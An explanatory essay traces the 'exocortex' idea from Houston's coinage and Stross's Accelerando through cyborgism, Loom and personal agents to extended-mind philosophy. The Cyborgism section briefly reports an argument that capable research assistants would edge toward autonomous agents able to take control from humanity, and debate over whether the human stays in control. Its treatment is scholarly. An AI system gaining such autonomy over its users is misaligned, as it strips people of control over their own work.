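# Exocortex: the idea of an outer layer of the mind, from transhumanism to language models

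## What "exocortex" meant before language models

An exocortex is a system outside the brain that takes part in a person's high-level thinking. Writers now often use the word for language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then continue a document, answer questions or direct other software. Kevin Yager's *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024) uses it for AI systems that would work on a researcher's behalf. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a paper on education, applies it to any AI that works closely enough with a person's thinking to extend what the two together can perceive, remember and think. Cyborgism, the proposal that people extend their thinking by steering a language model closely instead of delegating work to it, is a related idea. For about twenty years before the word was applied to language models, transhumanists, science-fiction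 readers and a few engineers used it without agreeing on what it meant.

"Exocortex" joins the Greek for "outside" to "cortex", which Science News describes as the outer layer of the brain "that handles higher-order thinking". The neocortex, the part of the cortex that only mammals have, makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Transhumanism is a movement that advocates using technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. A brain-computer interface detects the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a device. Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines* gives the example of BrainGate, an array of small electrodes that surgeons place in the motor cortex of paralysed people, and counts 13 recipients from 2004 on.

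### Licklider and Donald

In *Origins of the Term Exocortex* (2025), Ben Houston, who says he coined the word, credits four thinkers with the ideas behind it. The two most directly relevant are the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider and the psychologist Merlin Donald.

In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), Licklider granted that people already worked with machines in many ways but held that none of these arrangements was yet a symbiosis. Anders Sandberg quotes this passage at length in *Post-Human Design* (2021). Licklider hoped that engineers would soon couple brains and computers so tightly that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". Houston takes from this the idea of a machine that keeps pace with thought, unlike an ordinary tool, which sits idle until someone picks it up. But a symbiosis has two parties, so Licklider's computer remains a partner, whereas most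 later writers on the exocortex want it to be part of the person.

Donald described writing as external memory. Writing, diagrams and formal mathematics move storage and some computation out of the head, which changes how the mind works as well as how much it can hold. Someone who can write down the intermediate steps of a proof can follow an argument far too long for unaided memory. Houston accepts all of this but finds it insufficient because, in his view, symbols on paper affect what people can think about but do not intervene in the process by which one thought leads to the next.

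### Houston's definition and its date

Houston was an undergraduate in cognitive science when he defined an exocortex as "an organ outside the brain that aids in high-level thinking". His essay describes the evolution of the brain as the addition of regulators. The limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in emotion and drives, adjusts instinct; the neocortex adjusts emotion and action; the prefrontal regions at the front of the neocortex supervise planning, inhibition and working memory. An exocortex would be the next regulator, an artificial one. It would track the person's mental state, guide attention, correct faulty reasoning, shape what memory retrieves and keep goals in place over a long train of thought.

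An exocortex must have what Houston calls "regulatory access", meaning that it takes part in the loops that govern how thinking unfolds. Speed and knowledge are not enough. While a notebook can hold a plan, an exocortex in this sense would also detect that its owner's attention had left the plan and respond. The model for this arrangement came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose "subsumption architecture" controls a robot through layers. A higher layer can suppress or adjust a lower one, while the lower one keeps running on its own. The fourth influence was the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose "extended phenotype" treats the things an animal builds as effects of its genes, on a par with its body. Houston took from Dawkins the idea that an organism does not stop at its skin, but noted that a beaver's dam does not help govern the beaver's thinking.

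Comparative neuroscientists have mostly given up the picture of a brain that evolved by stacking new layers on old ones. The definition doesn't depend on that picture, since one part of a system can regulate another regardless of which came first. A second difficulty is that the regulatory account comes from a November 2025 essay, while the short definition that Houston quotes from 2000 doesn't mention regulation. He does recall expecting the first versions to connect to the prefrontal cortex, where the brain's executive functions are concentrated, and he now calls that the minimum case. Still, a reader who saw only the short definition in 2000 could have counted many things as exocortices that the essay excludes.

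The dates conflict as well. An old version of Wikipedia's entry on the exocortex dates the coinage to November 1998. Houston dates it to late 1999, and says he registered the domain exocortex.org that year and published the definition in May 2000 on Everything2, a website whose users write its entries. His account is first-hand, but he wrote it a quarter of a century later. The May 2000 date is the firmest of the three because it is the date of a published text.

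Nobody has yet built an exocortex by Houston's standard. He excludes brain implants, AI assistants and Yager's research agents because they add to what a person can do without mediating how the person thinks.

### Stross and the stolen glasses

Far more people met the idea through *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), a novel that the science-fiction writer Charles Stross assembled from stories he had begun publishing in 2001. Its early chapters follow Manfred Macx, who makes other people rich by giving ideas away and wears glasses that connect him to a large population of software agents. The second chapter, *Troubadour* (Stross, 2005), introduces his "metacortex", "a distributed cloud of software agents" that surrounds him on the network and borrows processing time from nearby machines, including his robot cat. Macx's thoughts pass into the cloud and start new agents, which research things and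 return at night with what they have learned. The narrator considers the cloud as much a part of Macx as whatever goes on inside his skull.

In the third chapter, "Tourist", Macx loses the cloud. In Edinburgh, a seventeen-year-old thief called Spring-Heeled Jack snatches his glasses and their belt pouch, and Macx sits on the cobblestones asking who he is. He recovers his first name within moments, but not why he came to Scotland or whom he was supposed to meet. He can still take in legal terms at a glance, and refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement that a hospital nurse hands him. He also still has what Stross calls "his voracious will to know", which leads him to trail a group of strangers across a park. One of them lends him a spare pair of glasses, and he uses them to download part of his metacortex from a backup. This restores his public opinions and his ability to send out a search,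 but his personal memories stay locked until he can prove his identity, and he feels as though he has lost fifty points of IQ.

Jack, meanwhile, has put on the glasses, which made no such check on him. They feed him market news and prompts, and he is soon hammering on the door of a church hostel, saying he is Manfred Macx and has a deal that will make the church rich. He knows from the agents about the minister's secret speculation in plutonium. The pitch fails because Macx habitually gives things away. Jack tries to tell the minister that he was going to sell him something, but the sentence ends in "free", and he makes a face of disgust. Half a minute later he is out on the steps. When Macx's partner Annette finds him in a pub, he greets her by a pet name, and she buys the glasses back for two hundred euros. That night Jack turns up at another door, says that he was Macx for a while and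 it hurt his head, and asks to be somebody else.

"In a very real sense, the glasses are Manfred," Stross writes, but this is only partly true in the plot. Macx's memories, contacts and current plans go with the glasses. He keeps his quickness with contracts, and Jack keeps his own accent and his own idea of what a deal is for, so neither has all of Macx. At the end of the chapter, in bed with Annette, Macx wonders how much of him is outside his head.

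Both chapters call Macx's cloud his "metacortex" rather than his "exocortex". In *Troubadour*, Macx worries that he sometimes feels like a puppet, then reassures himself that it is too early for anybody to be hacking "exocortices". In "Tourist", the word appears near the end, when Annette's exocortex is analysing a sample of data from an alien signal. A few lines later Stross gives the same job to her "implant". Annette has a network of implants in her head, of a kind that Macx has turned down, so the one exocortex in the chapter appears to be inside her skull. Readers have since applied the name to the cloud, as Houston does when he credits Stross with popularising the exocortex as a swarm of agents around a person's mind.

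Houston also complains that such fiction tends to leave out regulation and to treat the exocortex as an expansion of the personality. This is a little unfair to Stross. In one scene of *Troubadour*, Macx's metacortex runs a dream about his estranged wife while electrodes in his hypothalamus trigger revulsion and shame. It has been trying for weeks, without success, to break his attachment to her so that the divorce will be easier. A system that tries to change its owner's feelings to serve one of his goals is close to the regulator Houston describes.

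### Exoself, exosomatic memory, intelligence amplification

The most closely related term, "exoself", is older than "exocortex". According to Sandberg, it comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), where it means the supervisory software around a mind that already runs on a computer. Egan's exoself supplies the mind with information, monitors its state, alters that state on request and manages its virtual surroundings. Houston listed almost the same functions for the exocortex five years later, but Houston's exocortex has to work on living tissue.

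Sandberg then widened Egan's term, first in an online glossary of transhumanist vocabulary, to cover any system "linked to the self in a cooperative way" that extends mind or body. A wristwatch can be part of an exoself, and so can a motorcycle and its rider's leathers. His own example comes from a 2006 conference in Beijing, when Chinese censorship was blocking Wikipedia. The failed page requests made him realise that he had been looking things up almost constantly without noticing. He connects the episode to the extended-mind thesis, the philosophical claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, though his chapter leaves open whether they are. He also reads the theft in *Accelerando* as the theft of an exoself, which fits because Jack comes away with some of Macx's aims and identity as well as some of his thinking. The term "exocortex" is narrower than "exoself"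 because it covers only systems that take part in high-level thought, which excludes the motorcycle.

Exosomatic memory is memory that people keep outside the body, from scratches on bone to writing and databases. Some writers use the term only for a computer system connected directly to the brain. In both senses the term covers only storage, which was Donald's subject, whereas an exocortex has to do some of the thinking.

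Intelligence amplification means using information technology to strengthen human thought. Cyberneticians and computer pioneers pursued this goal in the 1950s and 1960s, while artificial intelligence researchers were trying to build machines that could think on their own. Sandberg traces the idea from Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 imagined a device called the memex as an "enlarged intimate supplement to one's memory", through Licklider to Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 paper proposed that the people developing such tools should be among the first to use them. An exocortex would be one way to amplify intelligence. A spreadsheet is another, though it need not be considered part of its user's mind.

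### Builders, scholars and the Wikipedia objection

Some people built an exocortex without a brain interface. *Exocortices*, by a security specialist who writes as The Doctor, describes the one he built himself. He wrote it after speaking at HOPE XI, a 2016 hacker conference in New York. His system ran on rented virtual machines in several countries, plus his own servers for jobs he would not trust to other people's hardware. Its small software agents used databases as memory. Each agent did one task, such as fetching a web page or filtering events, and passed its results to the next. After eleven years of trying to organize his files by hand, he gave up and used search software instead.

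The Doctor credits the concept to Licklider and says that a full exocortex would add parallel trains of thought, supply synthetic memories and reduce anxiety. He called the system he built an early implementation of a cognitive prosthetic, a device that replaces or adds to a mental function as an artificial limb does for a bodily one. The system gathered, stored and searched material and ran errands, which made it a well-organised set of tools by Houston's test.

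Scholars rarely used the word. The main exception is a 2012 paper by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, *Coalescing Minds*, which defines an exocortex as a prosthetic extension of the brain that integrates with it as seamlessly as the brain's own parts. In their thought experiment, two people whose brains were joined to such devices might gradually merge into one mind, and one person's personality might move over the years from an ageing brain into the device. This would require even tighter coupling than Houston asks for, and the paper reports no attempt to build anything. Sandberg also mentions a 2016 proposal for "exocortical cognition", which its author hoped would narrow the gap between human and artificial intelligence.

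In 2016 Wikipedia's editors argued over the entry on the exocortex. Critics objected that it described a science-fiction trope, and that the definition would fit a commonplace book from 1716 just as well (a notebook into which readers copied passages they wanted to find again). The objection is strong against the short definition of 2000, because such a book lies outside the brain and helps its owner think, and only the word "organ" excludes it. The objection also applies to The Doctor's servers, which did much the same work faster and on a larger scale. It does not apply to Houston's regulator, because a notebook does not monitor its owner or redirect anyone's attention, but by his own account nobody has ever built that regulator.

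## How language models came to be used as an exocortex

Unlike a commonplace book, which contains only what its owner copied into it, a language model can continue a thought that its user has only begun. From 2020, a few people spent hours a day using language models this way. They used base models, which behave quite differently from the chatbots most people know.

### Base models, assistants and agents

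A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the choice is random, the same opening can lead to different continuations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, call such a model a "multiverse generator" because anyone who keeps all the continuations and then continues each of them gets a branching tree of texts.

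An assistant is a base model trained further, usually on human ratings of its answers, to respond to requests consistently and helpfully. A base model may answer a question, but it may also add more questions, as if the document were an exam paper.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Developers typically build one by giving a language model software tools, a place to keep notes on its progress, and a loop that lets it keep trying. *My year with agents* (Cellini, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that acts as well as answers.

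### Janus and Loom

Much of the practice of thinking with a base model comes from the pseudonymous researcher janus. According to the profile *Janus*, the name first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group. That summer janus discovered GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and began playing with it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only way the public could use the model.

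Janus tells the story in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and janus. The first continuation was usually far worse than what the model could produce with luck, so janus kept pressing the retry button, which took fifteen seconds each time. Often several continuations of the same passage seemed worth pursuing, but the game had no way to save them. Janus kept the alternatives in linked documents, then in a canvas app, and finally wrote a web program that ran many games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once.

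The writing improved so much that janus almost believed the game's makers had swapped in a stronger model. They hadn't, and janus attributed the improvement to selection. In one story, a character broke off a fight to describe a "Loom of Time" that wove possible futures together. Janus branched the story and had another character ask about it. One of the branches contained an operating manual for the device, which described the kind of interface janus had been wanting. Once janus had direct access to GPT-3, janus built the interface and called it Loom.

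A session in Loom starts with a piece of text. Janus usually put an idea about AI inside a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, and seldom asked the model a question, so that the model would develop the idea by continuing the document. Loom then generated several continuations, usually fewer than five but sometimes as many as a hundred, depending on how soon a good one turned up. Janus read them, chose one and sometimes edited it, often by adding only a word or the first half of a sentence. The chosen text became the start of the next round, which usually began less than a paragraph later. Loom kept the rejected continuations in a tree, so janus could return to any of them and grow a different text from it. The largest of these trees had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

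Reynolds and McDonell, whose paper describes an early version of Loom, had the program branch more where the model's probability was spread over more tokens, because continuations from those points can differ and still make sense. At other points a base model gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing an alternative there produces nonsense.

### How much steering a choice supplies

A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, so a user who picks one of eight equally likely continuations supplies 3 bits. A hundred such picks supply 300 bits, enough to single out one path among 8¹⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), without the user writing a word. Gwern Branwen, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, estimates that the prompts people write for image generators carry less than half a bit per character, because English is so predictable. At half a bit per character, a user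 would have to type 600 characters, or roughly a hundred words, to supply 300 bits.

The 300 bits are a maximum, though. Branwen counts under 2 bits for each choice among four generated images, and treats all such figures as upper bounds because the choices are partly predictable. Suppose most of the eight continuations are broken, so that an onlooker could guess the user's pick nine times in ten. If the other picks are spread evenly over the remaining seven continuations, each pick supplies about 0.75 bits, and a hundred supply 75. A user who only rejects broken continuations keeps the text readable but gives little information about where they want it to go.

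Janus could steer a story towards almost anything, but only towards a limited amount at once. Janus found this mysterious, but it also fits the arithmetic. In the Loom of Time story, janus had selected for some revelation about the problem of the interface. The model contributed the idea that the revelation would take the form of a manual, along with nearly all of the wording.

A user who gets eight answers that differ only in phrasing has very little to choose between, which is one reason janus used base models almost exclusively. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes a severe loss of output diversity as a side effect of the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

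Reynolds and McDonell had five people test the early version of Loom. The testers wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three of them reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But when the interface made text easy to generate and awkward to change, users drifted into relying almost entirely on the model's output, as if playing a text adventure. Design flaws could also damage their sense that the work was theirs. In response, Reynolds and McDonell added features that required human effort, such as notes that aren't attached to the tree and branches that users can join back together. Five testers are too few to show how common the drift is, but it means that a person can make hundreds of choices and still mostly go along with the model.

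### The argument of "Cyborgism"

In February 2023 Kees and janus proposed this way of working as a strategy for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, had coined the name "cyborgism" for it. OpenAI had recently published a plan to hand much of alignment research to AI assistants, with humans mostly overseeing them, and Kees and janus thought this was dangerous.

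A base model makes a poor research assistant. It has no goal of its own, it loses track of long documents, it has no information about the date unless the text includes it, and its errors compound. Anyone who wants to delegate research to it has to fix these faults. Kees and janus argue that the same fixes would supply what is still missing from an autonomous agent that could take control of the future away from humanity. In their view, delegation would help only for a short time, because the dangerous agent would be close by the time the assistant became useful. They think a system that only answers questions would have the same problem, because a good one needs nearly all the same fixes.

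They would rather leave the model as it is and have a person supply what it lacks. A model with no goals will follow any line of thought, and one with a short memory can come to a problem fresh. Erratic output is a nuisance in a commercial product, where the worst answers matter most, but an advantage to someone who will read twenty answers and keep the best.

Kees and janus define a "cyborg" as a process in which a human operates the model with specialised tools and a good intuition for how it behaves, so that the tools extend the person's agency rather than replace it. The model contributes thoughts, but only human preferences coordinate them, so "the human is the only one steering". Several commenters questioned whether the human in such a system stays in control.

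The authors concede that usefulness and agency are hard to separate. In their example, a better shape and a finer aiming mechanism make a missile more accurate up to a point, but a computer that corrects its course in flight makes it much more accurate. A designer who keeps adding improvements like the computer ends up with an agent. The authors also expect people to be tempted to collect data on the human's part of the work and automate it.

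The longer-term aim is what they call a "neocortex prosthesis". It rests on the idea that much of the human brain is itself a predictive model, an inner simulator that people consult when they imagine a friend's advice or picture how a plan might fail. Kees, who admits to knowing very little about the brain, considers the likeness to GPT the most tenuous part of the argument. The post sets out five steps, with a warning that they are extremely speculative:

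1. People learn to use the model as they use their inner simulator, for instance to produce many loose ideas and then discard most of them.
2. Better software makes this faster and more natural. Loom is an early example.
3. Developers adjust the model, using records of people working with it, until it is more in step with the user. Each person might have a model of their own.
4. People who have become closely integrated with their models share them with one another, and so form "hiveminds".
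5. Hardware widens the connection. Brain recordings or eye-tracking would tell the model more than typed text can, and augmented-reality displays would carry information back.

The fourth step resembles the merging of minds that Sotala and Valpola imagined in 2012, with language models in place of brain implants. The fifth would bring back the brain link that Houston had in mind, but a cyborg in this sense is a person who regulates a model, whereas Houston wanted a device that regulates its owner's thinking.

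### What it achieved, and Amdahl's law

Janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was still too weak and the research was hard. Janus had used it to explore new framings, turn outlines into drafts and have simulated researchers criticise ideas. The period of intensive use lasted only about six months. Janus claimed that the larger benefit was indirect and came from learning how language models behave. In 2020, for example, janus wrote about why models do better when they reason step by step, two years before most researchers took notice. This is evidence that using a model for a long time helps a person understand models, but much weaker evidence that it improves their thinking about anything else. The post itself describes much of the evidence that cyborgism works as anecdotal.

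Commenters also raised an objection from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing about how much a faster part can speed up the whole. If a model makes a share p of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − p).

With p = 0.6, the work goes at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times faster, however good the model is. With p = 0.9, the limit is 10. One commenter would have been very surprised if cyborgism raised the rate of research by even 50%. By this formula, a 50% increase would mean that the model does a third of the work. The commenter expected agents to do better, since they can also take over the human's share.

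With Loom, the time goes into reading. A user who goes through 100 rounds of eight continuations, each a paragraph of 100 words, has to read 80,000 words, the length of a novel, to produce a text of 10,000. Kees and janus could answer that the formula measures only how fast people get through work they could already do, while their main hope was that people would do kinds of thinking that neither humans nor models could manage alone. But they had no clear example of such thinking.

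Another commenter replied that what limits a cyborg's usefulness also limits the damage it can do. An AI that improves itself might in theory gain power very quickly, whereas a cyborg whose AI component has no goals can't go much faster than its human. The reply is sound as long as the human keeps doing much of the work. But anyone who wants faster results has a reason to hand more of that work to the AI, and agents offered a way to do so.

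### From steering to delegation

Some researchers took up cyborgism. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction for newcomers, mentions work on it at AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two AI safety training programmes. The label soon came to be used more broadly, and the *Cyborgism* page on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, also lists a later post called "Personal agents".

The word "exocortex" does not appear in the post by Kees and janus, and clear, dated uses of it on LessWrong or Twitter from 2022 on are hard to find. The best-documented early use of the word for language models comes from a physical-sciences laboratory.

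*Towards a Science Exocortex*, a 2024 paper by Yager of Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposes a swarm of AI agents working for one researcher. Some would run experiments, others would process data, and others would search the literature and develop ideas. If the researcher were studying a new material, one agent might operate the X-ray instrument and choose the next sample, another might turn the images into usable data, and a third might look for related published results. The agents would exchange messages and bring only the most important decisions and results to the researcher. Yager thinks that brain interfaces might come later but that ordinary screens and keyboards are enough at first. If the agents were capable enough and worked together coherently, the researcher might experience the swarm as "an empowering expansion to their mental capabilities".

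A Loom user makes a decision at every paragraph, while Yager's researcher makes only the decisions that the agents judge important enough to refer to them. Yager's design avoids much of Amdahl's limit by giving up the steering that Kees and janus wanted to keep. Yager presented it as highly speculative, and listed how to organise the agents and how to connect the human to them among the problems still to solve.

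In *My forays into cyborgism*, Ruby of LessWrong describes the Exobrain, a working system for one person. Ruby wants it to count as part of the self because it takes over mental functions such as memory, managing attention, and choosing and switching tasks. Ruby says "Hey Exo" to a phone and talks. Software transcribes the recording, and a language model files it as a note or a task. A display called the Board gathers tasks, reminders, calendar events and notes, and a model revises it four times a day and whenever something new comes in.

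The main purpose is to help Ruby answer the question "What should I be doing right now?" If a friend mentions a video game at lunch, Ruby may play it that evening, even though Ruby would have chosen a book if the friend had mentioned both. Ruby makes the worse choice by forgetting the better option, so the Board keeps the options in view. The system also helps Ruby return to old subjects. Ruby wants to be able to announce a day of thinking about some problem in AI alignment and get back every earlier thought on it, instead of working them out again.

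Ruby still chooses the tasks, because the models don't yet do it well. But Ruby delegates much of the Exobrain's work to the models, which sort, search and summarise without Ruby picking among their outputs, and update the Board when Ruby isn't there. Ruby would eventually like them to go through each day's records and think the thoughts that a smarter, less biased Ruby with more time would have had. This is called cyborgism, but it has little in common with Loom.

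By 2026 people were calling personal agents an exocortex. *Manfred Macx's Exocortex* (2026) returns to Stross's hero and his glasses, and attributes his productivity to offloading his executive function, the ability to hold context, set priorities and switch tasks without losing track. *Architecting a Humane Exocortex*, an undated essay, reports that people now build swarms of agents "as daily infrastructure", with software such as OpenClaw. Others do similar things under other names. Cellini has a "second brain" that can turn a voice note into a saved article, a reminder and an idea on an editorial list, without Cellini opening an app. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen proposes models that learn to emulate their user's values and preferences to amplify the user, which is close to the third step towards the neocortex prosthesis.

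Houston had objected to this use of the word in November 2025. He granted that Yager's swarm revives part of his idea, because it works persistently on one person's behalf. But he argued that the swarm takes no part in how that person thinks, and that today's tools "amplify output but not coherence". He suspected that people prefer the weaker meaning because a machine that supervises someone's goals and reasoning comes uncomfortably close to that person's identity.

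The complaint applies to Yager's agents and Cellini's errands. It applies less well to Ruby's Exobrain, which collects data on sleep, heart rate and computer use, sends reminders, and brings back old thoughts when they are relevant. Houston had listed goal-keeping and memory retrieval among the functions of an exocortex. But the Exobrain doesn't follow a train of thought in progress, so although it can show Ruby the right task, it doesn't detect mistakes in the reasoning that follows.

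## Can a language model be part of its user's mind?

Ruby wants the Exobrain to count as part of the self. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued that things outside the body can be part of the self, and most later discussion starts from their paper. Clark is listed first because, according to a footnote, he believed the central thesis more strongly.

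### Tetris, Otto and Inga

In the video game Tetris, a player rotates falling shapes to fit them into gaps below. Imagining a shape rotated 90 degrees takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of working it out in their heads first. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if the implant's rotation is part of that player's thinking, then the rotation on the screen is part of an ordinary player's thinking too. The two cases differ only in whether the rotation happens inside or outside the skull, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

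Under the general rule that philosophers later named the parity principle, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking inside the head. One might object that a mind is what a person can bring to any situation, and a calculator is easy to leave at home. Clark and Chalmers agree that reliability matters, but point out that sleep and drunkenness also interrupt the brain's abilities.

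The case of Otto and Inga extends the argument from processes, as in the Tetris example, to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she searched her memory, since most of what people believe is not on their minds at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, too, believed it before he opened the notebook.

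Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there. The two men believe different things although only their notebooks differ, so a belief can depend partly on what is in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address. Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory, and adding a clause about the notebook to every explanation of what Otto does would be what they call "one step too many".

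Four features of Otto's case make the notebook a convincing part of his mind:

1. Constant use: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it might be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he reads there without checking it.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

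Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They thought the Internet would probably "fail on multiple counts" unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That exception covers far more people now than it did in 1998. They also allowed that a person's beliefs might lie partly in a spouse, a secretary or an accountant, given enough trust, reliance and access.

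### The same argument for a language model

For a language model, the argument would run as follows:

1. Anything that does the job of thinking or believing is part of a person's mind, whether it is inside the head or outside.
2. An outside resource does the job of believing when the person's use of it meets the four conditions.
3. Some people's use of a language model meets them.
4. For those people, the model is part of the mind.

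The philosopher Robert Rupert argues in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* that the parity principle in the first premise cannot by itself determine what counts as cognitive. To judge whether a process would count as thinking if it happened in the head, one must already have some idea of what thinking is. According to the University of Colorado's summary of his book *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind* (2009), Rupert holds that cognition belongs to the integrated set of mechanisms behind abilities such as memory, language and decision-making, and that this set most likely lies inside the organism. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that philosophers need any such principle for deciding what is cognitive.

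Rupert had already set out a rival view, embedded cognition, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). On this view, a mind depends heavily on its surroundings but stays inside the organism. For example, someone who knows that a friend is the only other person in the room can find the friend by looking for something that moves, without keeping a detailed picture of the room in mind. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of the person. Rupert adds that nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if embedded cognition explains as much as extended cognition, scientists should prefer it because it requires less change to what they already accept.

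Clark and Chalmers can answer that their explanation of Otto is simpler. That reply works well for a notebook that Otto uses without thinking, but badly for someone who wonders whether to ask a language model, asks, and then wonders whether the answer is right. Rupert's explanation describes that person better, because the extra steps that seemed pointless in Otto's case do occur.

### The pencil that thinks

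Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa attack the second premise in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are connected to the muscle but are not part of it. Constant use, easy access and trust are all forms of connection, so on this view no amount of them would make a notebook part of Otto's memory.

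For Adams and Aizawa, whether something counts as thinking depends on the nature of the process. They say thinking must involve "non-derived content". A stop sign means what it does because people have agreed on it, whereas a thought about a tree does not get its meaning from an agreement. They also hold that the brain handles information by principles of its own. As evidence, they pointed out that brains could process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive a car, while phones, cameras and personal computers could not. Computers now do all three, so this evidence no longer holds. The claim could still be true, because a language model may produce fluent text by principles quite unlike the brain's.

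Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, yet nobody excludes it from the monkey's mind for that reason. The four conditions were meant to show when an object joins a larger system that thinks, and Clark says it barely makes sense to ask whether the object is "cognitive" on its own. He also imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of printed pages that they can recall and read later. The words on those pages have only conventional meanings, but most people would still count the images as part of a Martian's memory. Clark thinks only a prejudice in favour of what is inside the skull keeps them from saying the same of Otto's notebook.

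Clark's reply is convincing about parts and wholes, but a language model is less obviously a part than a notebook is. For the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposed that the models people talk to are "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs". Something with belief-like states may come closer than a notebook to what Adams and Aizawa require. But it also looks less like part of its user's mind and more like a second party, as Licklider's computer was. The example of the secretary allows a second party to be part of someone's mind, but only where trust is very high.

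In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the 1998 argument commits a fallacy, but they add a requirement. Thinking spreads across a person and a device only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. A writer who publishes a model's false statement has to correct it, and the model bears none of the blame, so by this standard the thinking is still the writer's alone.

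### Clark's optimism and the problem of trust

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) treats building "hybrid thinking systems" that take in non-biological resources as part of human nature. If so, it is unsurprising that people build them with language models, though a hybrid system could still be what Rupert calls embedded. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes an interview in which Clark expects people to "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." Clark says there that extension depends on how well the outside information fits with what the brain knows, so a model that holds its user's own material is a better candidate than one that holds only other people's.

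Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but a sensible user checks what a language model says, because models make mistakes and often state them confidently. A well-used model therefore fails the condition of automatic trust and is "consulted, not extended". Clark's own version of the condition supports this argument, since it contrasts information from a true extension of the mind with other people's opinions, which call for scrutiny. Margondai and colleagues prefer to call such systems "AI extenders", a term José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 that does not require automatic trust.

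Other writers have loosened or replaced the old category. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a paper on delusions that people form together with chatbots, describes a "second wave" of extended-mind theorists. They require only that a tool complement the brain so that the thinking would not be the same without it, even if the tool doesn't match anything in the brain. This standard suits language models, but many ordinary tools would also meet it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for generative AI, using drawing and writing as examples.

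### Five cases

| Case | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: he wrote the entries |
| Macx's glasses | Yes | Yes, until the theft | Mostly | His memories, yes; his agents' discoveries, no |
| Loom session with a base model | No: only during sessions | Yes, while Loom is open | No: the user rejects most of the text | Only for text the user has already chosen |
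| Chat assistant that remembers its user | For some users | Usually, if the software finds the right note | Varies | What the user told it, yes; the rest, no |
| Agent that works overnight | No: it works while the user is away | Only once it reports | Varies | The task, yes; the findings, no |

Macx comes closest to Otto, but he relies on technology that Stross invented. Among real systems, the assistant that remembers its user comes closest, though its access to its notes is less direct than Otto's access to his notebook. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a similar system, "Digital Andy", by connecting a language model to 58 of Clark's publications. Software turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. When they divided the publications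 into paragraphs, Digital Andy could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. When they used longer sections, the search missed the passage, although it was still in the store, and the model did not recognise that Clark had a cat. An assistant that searches its notes in this way could fail to find something its user told it, even though the note still exists.

Smart and colleagues asked whether the store extended the model's own abilities as the notebook extends Otto's, and they concluded that it did not. One difficulty was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate program started each of Digital Andy's searches. A similar difficulty arises for people whose assistants select what to bring up, or whose agents work overnight. It can't be decisive for memory, because memories often come to mind unbidden and are still the person's own. An overnight agent is a harder case because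 it may carry out a whole line of reasoning without its user, who receives the result in the morning much as an employer receives a report.

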